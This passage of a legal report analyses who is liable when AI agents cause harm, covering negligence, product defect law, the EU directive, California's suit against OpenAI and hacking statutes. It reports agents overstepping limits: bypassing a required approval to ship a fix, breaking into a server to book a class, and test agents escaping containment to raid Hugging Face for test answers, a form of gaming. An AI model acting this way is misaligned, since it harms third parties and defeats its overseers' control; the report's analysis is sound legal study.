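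The section lets defendants raise any other defence and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", meaning that party's share of the blame. If the wholesaler's case arose in California, D could not blame the agent for acting on its own, but it could still blame S for leaving out the comparison with sales. S could blame D for the zero, and M could argue that it could not have foreseen a shortage at D.

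Since software is presumably not a "person or entity", a jury should not be able to give the agent 40% of the blame and reduce P's damages by that amount. This is AB 316's most useful effect, given how readily people in the experiments blamed the AI. The law bars the defence that the agent acted by itself, but it leaves a similar one, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. P must still prove duty, breach and causation.

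### Proof without opening the model

Some members of the Singapore group thought a claimant might never find out what went wrong inside an AI system. With ordinary code, a claimant can pay an expert to inspect it if the developer hands it over. With a trained model, the expert would also have to examine the training data, and no rule determines how much data is enough or how varied it must be. Other members thought these difficulties were familiar and that courts could manage them.

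Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability" (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington expects that claimants in the United States will usually have to show negligence in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, because courts are unlikely to hold companies strictly liable for AI that judges consider socially useful. He thinks negligence will be hard to prove while standards for reasonable AI safety are still forming, but that negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

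Lior's example works well because a red light is a clear rule and one company usually answers for the car. In Alice's case, an assistant that breaks into a server has plainly done something wrong, but no single company usually answers for it, and the break-in alone doesn't show whether Y or the model developer was careless. In the wholesaler's case, no single company usually answers for the agent either, and there is no clear rule against what it did, since cancelling an order is normal business.

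Calo's list is more useful to P. The evidence of what D did wrong is in D's instruction, permissions and stock list, and P can obtain all of it without knowing how M's model works. To make a case against S, P would ask for the tests that S ran and check whether any of them used a list with a wrong minimum. The model's inner workings would matter only if P accused M of training it badly.

### How much a defendant must foresee

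A defendant who caused the harm through carelessness may still escape liability if the harm was too remote, which depends on whether it was foreseeable. IMDA's paper distinguishes three things that a defendant might have foreseen.

| What someone might foresee | Does the law require it? | The wholesaler | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: that the agent could cause harm at all | Yes, for a duty to exist | Cutting stock can cause shortages | An agent that can use a browser can damage other people's systems |
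| Type: that it could cause this type of harm | Yes, for damages | Patients may suffer without their medicine | Disputed |
| Manner: that the harm could happen in this way | Generally not | A zero in the list, with no other limit on stock | A break-in while the server was down |

The 1963 Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* shows that a defendant can be liable even when the harm came about in an unforeseeable way. Workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

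The same reasoning applies to many surprising acts by agents. In IMDA's example, a company runs a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent would lose people money, for instance through bad trades.

How much this helps a claimant depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Almost anything a trading agent does is foreseeable if the harm is described as "financial loss", but very little is if it is described as "financial loss through theft". The Singapore group found it hard to separate foreseeable from unforeseeable harm in Alice's case, where breaking into a server was arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books classes.

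Some members proposed getting around the problem by arguing that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so the unpredictability is itself foreseeable, and anyone who builds or runs an agent has accepted the risk. They also pointed out that autonomy is a design choice, since somebody decided to give Alice's agent a browser. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

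The objection to this argument is that if "something unexpected" counts as a foreseeable type of harm, every harm is foreseeable and the requirement has no effect. A firm that had been careless in any way would then be liable for whatever its agents did, even if the carelessness had little to do with the harm. The group concluded that foreseeability was likely to remain a problem without a defined type of harm.

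Agents sometimes misbehave in ways that people have seen before, even though the reply is right that they are unpredictable in general. A member of the group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix. Alice's agent did something similar when it could not reach her. The agents in the gym booking and the PocketOS deletion also got past an obstacle by using access that nobody had meant them to use. A firm that supplied a browsing agent in 2024 might have had a fair excuse for not foreseeing this type of conduct, but a firm that supplies one in December 2026 can hardly call it unforeseeable, even if it could not have guessed which server the agent would enter.

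P would have less trouble proving foreseeability than Alice's victims would. D knew that patients needed its medicines, and wholesalers hold stock to avoid running out. S knew what D sold and must have known that business records contain mistakes, so it could have foreseen a shortage without knowing about this particular zero. M could foresee only that a model which follows instructions literally will sometimes follow bad ones, which is probably too general to make M liable for P's injury.

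A defendant that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, even if it foresaw the harm. Hawthorne therefore asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders. That question doesn't arise for D in the wholesaler's case, because a €5,000 check would probably have been enough.

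## Showing that the product was defective

In a product liability claim, P has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that S was careless. Liability is strict in that sense, although a maker still owes nothing if its product had no defect.

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a missing bolt in one car. A design defect is an unsafe design, so it affects every unit. A failure to warn means the maker left out instructions or warnings that would have made the product safer.

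"It worked as designed" is a good answer to a claim of manufacturing defect. S could show that D's copy of the agent matched every other copy and did what S intended. But a design claim challenges what S intended, and a failure-to-warn claim challenges what S told D. The answer may even help P, because it rules out a one-off fault and leaves the design as a likely explanation.

### How American courts judge a design

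California has two tests for a design defect, which SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* discusses in relation to social media. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in normal or foreseeable use. The other test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Many other states require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the risk.

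Suppose S's agent can cancel medicine orders without asking anyone. A wholesaler would probably expect it to cancel surplus orders but not the last delivery of a medicine that customers bought last week, so the design would fail the consumer expectations test if that test applied. It may not apply, because California's courts reserve it for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and few people have a settled idea of what a purchasing agent should do with a recorded minimum of zero.

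The risk-benefit test suits P better, but P's case depends largely on which alternative P proposes. If P argued that the agent should ask about every order change, S could reply that 20 hours of approvals a week would remove much of the reason for having an agent. Asking only about cancellations that leave a medicine with no delivery due would take far less time, but P would again have to show that D's buyer would have refused this cancellation.

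The best alternative design for P to propose is probably one that automatically compares recorded minimums with recent sales, since it does not depend on an attentive buyer. The court would weigh the cost of that design against the losses it would prevent, much as it would in negligence, so in the United States the defect and negligence claims will often succeed or fail together. The main advantage of the defect claim for P is that the court judges the design regardless of what S's engineers knew or discussed.

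For a failure-to-warn claim, P would argue that S should have told D that the agent accepts every recorded minimum as correct. P would also have to show that D would have checked its list if warned. A warning would not necessarily defeat the design claim, because a maker generally can't use a warning to excuse a danger that it could reasonably have removed by changing the design.

### Garcia and whether an app is a product

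Product liability law developed around physical goods, and software companies often argue that they provide a service rather than a product. *Garcia v Character Technologies* is the best-known test of that argument for AI. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. A chatbot on the Character.AI app had allegedly encouraged him, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

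In May 2025 a federal court in Florida held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design, such as her complaints that it did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations fell outside product liability. The defendants also argued that the Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech, but the court was not prepared to hold that it was speech at that stage.

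The line between design and content is hard to draw for a chatbot, because a chatbot affects people mainly through what it writes. It should be easier for a purchasing agent. P complains that the agent cancelled an order, and the ideas in the cancellation message harmed no one.

The court also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed AI technology and computing power without which the app could not have existed. P would struggle to say the same of M if M had only sold S access to a general model and left S to design the agent.

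Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as extending to AI systems an approach that courts had already used for social media. But the court was only deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed Garcia's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. No jury decided whether the app was defective. Another case may reach a jury, since Axios counted a dozen lawsuits over harm that ChatGPT allegedly contributed to.

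### How a jury divided fault between Tesla and a driver

*Benavides v Tesla* reached a verdict. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The claims that went to trial concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings.

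Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Of about $129 million in total compensation, Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, so the amount depends much less on the division of fault than one would expect from the percentages.

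The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber and other business groups filed a brief in July arguing that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt non-standard features. A lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

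If the appeal court accepts the Chamber's argument, S could argue that it had no duty to add a comparison with sales when competing agents had none. For now, the verdict shows that a maker can be liable even when the person supervising its system was plainly inattentive. But it is one jury's view of one crash, and a percentage reveals little about the jury's reasons. D's failure also differed from McGee's, because nobody at D was supposed to watch each cancellation.

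### When the EU's new directive applies

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, rewrote the EU's rules. It applies to products that a maker places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give the date as 9 December, which was in the original text until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May.

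Earlier products stay under the old directive, 85/374/EEC from 1985, even if they cause harm later. Lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software. If S first supplied its agent in November 2026, P might therefore have to argue that the agent was a product.

A "substantial modification" could later bring the agent under the new rules. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, this means a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment and that also changes or increases the danger. An update that let a forecasting assistant start cancelling orders might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

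Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest ahead. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some countries have probably finished since then.

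If P's country misses the deadline, P generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private firm like S. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and P might have a claim against the state for failing to act.

### What makes an agent defective in the EU

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so D's own low expectations would not lower it. A court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, any ability the product has to keep learning, and the effects of other products likely to be used with it.

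Under the directive's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This would help the victims of Alice's assistant, which broke into a server to book a class. It would help P less, because the wholesaler's agent followed a literal instruction in a fairly predictable way.

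S would argue that the agent was, at worst, bad at managing stock. The directive concerns safety, not fitness for use, and a purchasing program that leaves a shelf empty is usually ineffective rather than unsafe. P would reply that S supplied this one to a medicine wholesaler, where a shortage can injure people. P's argument seems better, but no court has yet ruled on the question under the new directive.

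P could not win just by showing that the minimum-stock list was wrong, because information is not a product under the directive and the list belonged to D. P would have to show that mistakes in business records are foreseeable, so a safe agent would have handled the zero. If the court agrees, D's error does not reduce what S owes P. If the court instead decides that an agent may rely on its customer's records, there is no defect and S owes P nothing under the directive.

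### Who counts as the manufacturer

Liability falls mainly on manufacturers, a term that includes anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it. Component makers can also be liable.

| Firm | Role under the directive | Position if P sues |
|---|---|---|
| S | Manufacturer of the agent | Liable if the agent was defective and caused the injury |
| M | Manufacturer of the model, a component | Liable if the model was defective and made the agent defective |
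| T | Manufacturer of the forecasting tool, a component | Liable on the same terms as M, but nothing suggests that the tool was defective |
| D | User of the agent | Not liable under the directive, but P can still sue in negligence |

M also has a defence if the agent was defective because of S's design or S's instructions to M. P could argue that a safe model would flag a minimum of zero for a medicine that sells every week. M would reply that it makes a general model and that S decided what checks a purchasing agent needed. M's reply is stronger on these facts.

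D could become a manufacturer by building an agent for its own use, which the definition also covers. It could also become one by substantially modifying S's agent without S's consent and then putting it into service, for example by adding a tool that cancels orders to an agent that S designed only to draft them. Setting a 15% target and a €50,000 limit looks like ordinary use. A deployer that wants to avoid a manufacturer's liability therefore has some reason to buy an agent instead of building one.

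The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an agent platform for free would usually not be liable under it. But if S built that platform into an agent it sold, S would be liable for defects in the platform as well as in the rest of the agent.

If S is based outside the EU, P can sue the importer or S's authorised representative in the EU. A foreign firm that supplies an agent directly over the internet may have neither, and then P would have to pursue S abroad.

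### Which losses P and C can claim

P can claim the whole €820,000 if national law allows compensation for each part of it, such as pain and suffering. A health insurer that has already paid for some of P's treatment may be able to claim that part in P's place.

Clinic C cannot claim its €180,000 under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and C is a business. The directive also covers only injury, certain damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, while C's cost of emergency supply is purely financial. C therefore has to rely on its contract with D.

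### Getting evidence and proving the defect

A claimant often cannot prove a defect without documents that the maker holds. If P presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order S to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. S may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that others can understand. The court can protect trade secrets, but S cannot keep its test results from P just by calling them confidential.

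This duty applies only to the parties to the case. D holds the history of the minimum-stock list, so if P sued S alone, national rules would determine whether P could get it. P therefore has a practical reason to sue D in negligence at the same time.

The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

- S fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- P shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, possibly including some rules under the EU AI Act.
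- P shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

P cannot use the last of these, because the agent did not malfunction. The disclosure rule is more promising. If S never tested the agent on a list with a wrong minimum, S would have to disclose that or risk the presumption that the agent was defective.

Another presumption is available when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. P would then need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity, and P would not have to explain how the model works. But S could reply that this shortage has a simple cause: the agent read a zero and cancelled an order. The presumption may therefore be of little help to someone injured by an agent whose logs clearly show what went wrong. S may rebut any of these presumptions.

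The threshold could be lower in some countries. Reed Smith found that the draft laws implementing the directive in Finland and Sweden used less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". The directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary this threshold, so a court may have to decide whether they can.

### Updates and other defences

A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. But this defence does not cover a defect caused by software within the maker's control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. The maker keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, so the defence is much weaker for software.

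Suppose S replaces M's model with a newer version that follows instructions more literally, and the agent begins to cancel orders that the old version would have kept. S could not defend itself by proving that the agent was safe when D bought it. The same applies if S learns from another customer that the agent accepts wrong minimums and does not fix the problem. The directive does not itself require S to issue updates, but S is liable for harm caused by a defect that a necessary safety update would have removed. S would have a stronger defence if it had sent D the fix and D had not installed it.

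S may also try the development risk defence, which excuses a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so S's own ignorance is irrelevant. S could have discovered its agent's trust in recorded minimums by testing it once with a wrong one. The defence suits newer problems better. Before Vaid's experiments in November 2026, for instance, a firm might have argued that nobody could have known how readily agents copy one another's cheating. Finland plans to keep excluding this defence, according to Reed Smith, so S could not use it there.

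### Joint liability

If S and M are both liable, P can recover the full €820,000 from either of them, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. S's €60,000 cap has no effect on P's claim. If T is a small enterprise, S may have agreed not to recover from it, but P could still sue T for a defect in its tool.

In *Benavides*, Tesla owed compensation only for its own 33% of the fault. Under that approach, a court that gave S 33% of the fault and D the rest would order S to pay €270,600, and P would have to get the other €549,400 from D. Under the directive, S would owe P the full €820,000 and would have to pursue D under national law. The EU rule protects P if D is insolvent, but it makes S pay for a mistake that was mostly D's.

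### Partners that an agent chooses for itself

The directive works best when a maker chooses its components before selling the product. S is liable for a defective component only if it was within S's control, meaning S added, authorised or consented to it. According to the recitals, a maker does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or failing to forbid it.

Suppose D's agent finds an outside forecasting tool in a public directory, connects to it during a run and relies on its bad forecast. S had never heard of the tool. S would say that it only made the connection possible, like the maker of a television on which the owner installs an app. The difference is that S's own software, rather than the owner, chose the tool. If S marketed the agent as able to find new tools, there is a good argument that S authorised the connection in advance. The recitals can be read either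 way.

The outside tool would probably not qualify as a "related service", which can count as a component. A related service is one whose absence would stop the product from performing one of its functions. If the agent could have picked any of ten forecasting tools, it could have performed the same function without this one.

P could also sue the tool's maker directly, if the tool is a commercial product and P can identify who supplied it. If the agent bought only a forecast, the supplier may argue that it sold information, which is not a product. This could leave a gap in liability, because S did not control the tool and the supplier did not sell a product.

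P can avoid most of these problems by claiming that the agent itself was defective because it relied on unknown tools without checking them. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the agent, and S plainly expected the agent to use other products. P would have to prove only one defect, and P already knows who made the agent. The claim would be harder to win if the agent had made sensible checks and the tool had passed them.

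### The AI Liability Directive that never became law

The Product Liability Directive does not help P against D because D was only a user. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have filled part of that gap by making it easier to prove fault-based claims, such as negligence, against developers and users of AI.

The proposed AI liability directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. It also included a "presumption of causality". Under certain conditions, a claimant who had proved the defendant's fault could have asked the court to presume that the fault led to what the AI did. The defendant could have rebutted that presumption.

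In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The Parliament's consumer protection committee then called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). No claimant can rely on the proposal, though some recent papers still cite it as if it were law.

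P has lost little by the withdrawal, because a purchasing agent would probably not have counted as high-risk and the log already links D's unchecked list to the cancellation. People lost more if a deployer harmed them through an AI system they cannot inspect, especially if the harm was purely financial. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so they must prove fault and causation under national rules that differ between countries.

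## When regulators and prosecutors step in

P and C can sue because each lost something, but a public authority can act without a victim, and sometimes before any harm has occurred. P wants compensation, whereas a regulator usually wants a penalty and an order that makes the firm change its practices. The penalty goes to public funds, so a regulator could punish D while P still had to pay for treatment.

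Since voters amended California's Unfair Competition Law in 2004, private claimants have had to show that they lost money or property. The state's Attorney General does not have to, and only public lawyers can seek civil penalties under the law. The Attorney General can also demand documents before suing, while a private claimant like P usually has to sue first.

### California's case against OpenAI

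The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used this law to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models. Agents built on those models left the research environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions and estimated that the intrusion lasted two and a half days.

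Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets while looking for the answers to a test. This looks like specification gaming, since stealing the answers can raise a score without showing the skill the test measures.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also says that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public models, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. These allegations don't depend on a malfunction in the models, because the state is challenging OpenAI's decision to run the tests this way.

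The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by assuring the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. The state also alleges public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. In its announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

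The deception theory looks easier to prove than nuisance, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. Nuisance law developed to deal with problems like blocked roads and polluted rivers, though California has stretched it before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. But that paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has since fixed its testing environment. The state would have to show that a danger remains.

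Its best evidence on that point may be OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The larger number needs careful reading because, as Rijo (2026) points out in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, the state's announcement refers to at least 80 "cyber incidents", while the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders.

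The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each defendant, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If each of the 17,600 actions counted instead, it would be $88 million. California courts can allow a high count. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge counted individual misleading communications as separate violations.

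The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. These orders could matter more than the penalties, because an order on how OpenAI tests its models would affect every later experiment.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than normal, but it does not address the claim that the company misled people.

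No court has ruled on the allegations, many of which concern facts the state does not know directly. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and complains that it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state with subpoena power struggles to get the records, an injured individual will probably find it harder.

Other states may follow. In August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Florida had already sued over ChatGPT in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and also bringing negligence and strict liability claims (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

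### Hacking laws and intention

California's suit is civil, and a criminal case over the same events would be much harder. Stan (2026) observes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had broken into another company, but nobody is sure who is liable when an agent does it unasked.

Most serious crimes require a state of mind as well as an act, and the law does not recognise software as having one. A prosecutor therefore has to find a person who had the required state of mind. This is easy if someone told the agent to break into a computer system, because the agent is then just a tool, but difficult if everyone involved wanted the agent to do something lawful.

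The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. An engineer who carelessly lets an agent escape from a test has not intentionally accessed the computer it reaches. California's equivalent statute requires the person to act knowingly.

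### The AI browser ruling

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided who "accesses" a website when an AI agent clicks through it. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote the opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The court was the first federal appeals court to apply the federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

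Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. It also objected that Perplexity did not make the assistant identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it. In March a lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued.

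Perplexity argued that any intent behind the assistant's actions was the user's, because the software does only what the user directs. Amazon replied that the assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so its conduct should count as Perplexity's.

The court agreed with Perplexity that the company had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. Smith took this to mean a person and considered the assistant a tool, however advanced. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so on these facts the user accessed the store with the assistant's help. Because the statute is mainly a criminal one, courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. The judge also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices.

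The court cancelled the order against Perplexity but left open whether a company with more control over an agent might itself gain entry, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms for users. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the legal writer Kit Yona. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

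Many agents run on their provider's servers and connect to websites from there, so those providers cannot argue that their computers never connected to the website's. The Hugging Face incident differs even more from the browser case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, with no outside user. A court might well find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the access.

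The ruling also leaves some risk for users. If the user is the one who accesses a website, the next question is what the user intended. In the gym case, Andrew had only asked whether the agent could move him up the waitlist, so he has a good defense. His defense would be weaker if he had learned how the agent did it and then told it to try again.

### Whose knowledge or recklessness could count

Criminal liability may depend on the state of mind of people such as the user, the engineers who ran the agent and the managers who approved it. Under the usual American definition, someone is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who has seen an agent break into outside systems and runs it again with the same access may fit that definition. An engineer who never read the warnings is at most negligent, which is rarely enough for a serious crime.

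California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Which of the two happened may not matter much in the civil suit, but a prosecutor would need to know. People also cannot protect themselves by choosing not to find out, because American courts treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

In a company, knowledge may be spread among many people. At D, the record keeper knew that the minimum was zero, the buyers knew that the medicine sold, and management knew that the agent had no other limit on how far it could cut stock. Together they knew enough to foresee the shortage, though perhaps none of them knew enough alone. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add up what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to establish intent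 this way, and they are right, because people who each know a harmless fact have not jointly decided to do anything wrong.

Some offences do not require a guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to make sure someone did it properly. Legislators could write a similar offence for harm caused by AI agents, which would give senior managers a strong reason to check that controls work. The offence should apply only to managers with real power over those controls. Otherwise the law would create a "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

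### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties that apply whether or not anyone is harmed. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months.

| In force from | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, such as M | Document the model and inform the firms that build on it; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks |
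| 2 August 2026 | Providers of systems that deal directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit | The high-risk duties described below |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same |

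A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document and test it, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether it complies before selling it. A deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and ensure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the firm's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

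Agents fit these roles badly. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider specifies, but a general-purpose agent has no single purpose. Suppose an office manager tells one to "sort out summer hiring", and it scores the applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk area, and a firm that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But here the agent chose the method, and nobody at the firm decided to change the system's purpose. The firm may also be unable to perform those duties, because it can't test or document a model it has never seen.

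The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its components and tools, except for most free and open-source ones. A provider cannot sign an agreement in advance with a supplier that the agent finds during a run. The Act also requires a new assessment after some changes to a system, which can work only if someone can tell when the system has changed.

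*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The advice is also good for deployers, but it works only if the agent's tools are fixed. The conclusion can also be read as a point in the Act's favour, since there is a decent case for keeping agents with untraceable behaviour out of recruitment and credit.

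### Older laws and reporting deadlines

Consumer law mostly applies to agents through the claims firms make about them. A company that advertises that its agent always asks before spending money may be misleading customers if the agent often doesn't ask, even if nobody has lost anything yet.

Data-protection law applies to what agents do with personal information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a breach includes accidental loss and unauthorised disclosure, even if no outsider breaks in. The calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment to a colleague could have caused a breach, although every tool it used worked correctly.

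Several of these laws require firms to report incidents quickly.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
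| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the provider | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how the data is used | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible |

The definitions of a reportable incident limit these duties more than the deadlines do. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not have to be reported. The EU's definition of a serious incident suits agents better because it does not require a malfunction.

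### What reaches the wholesaler

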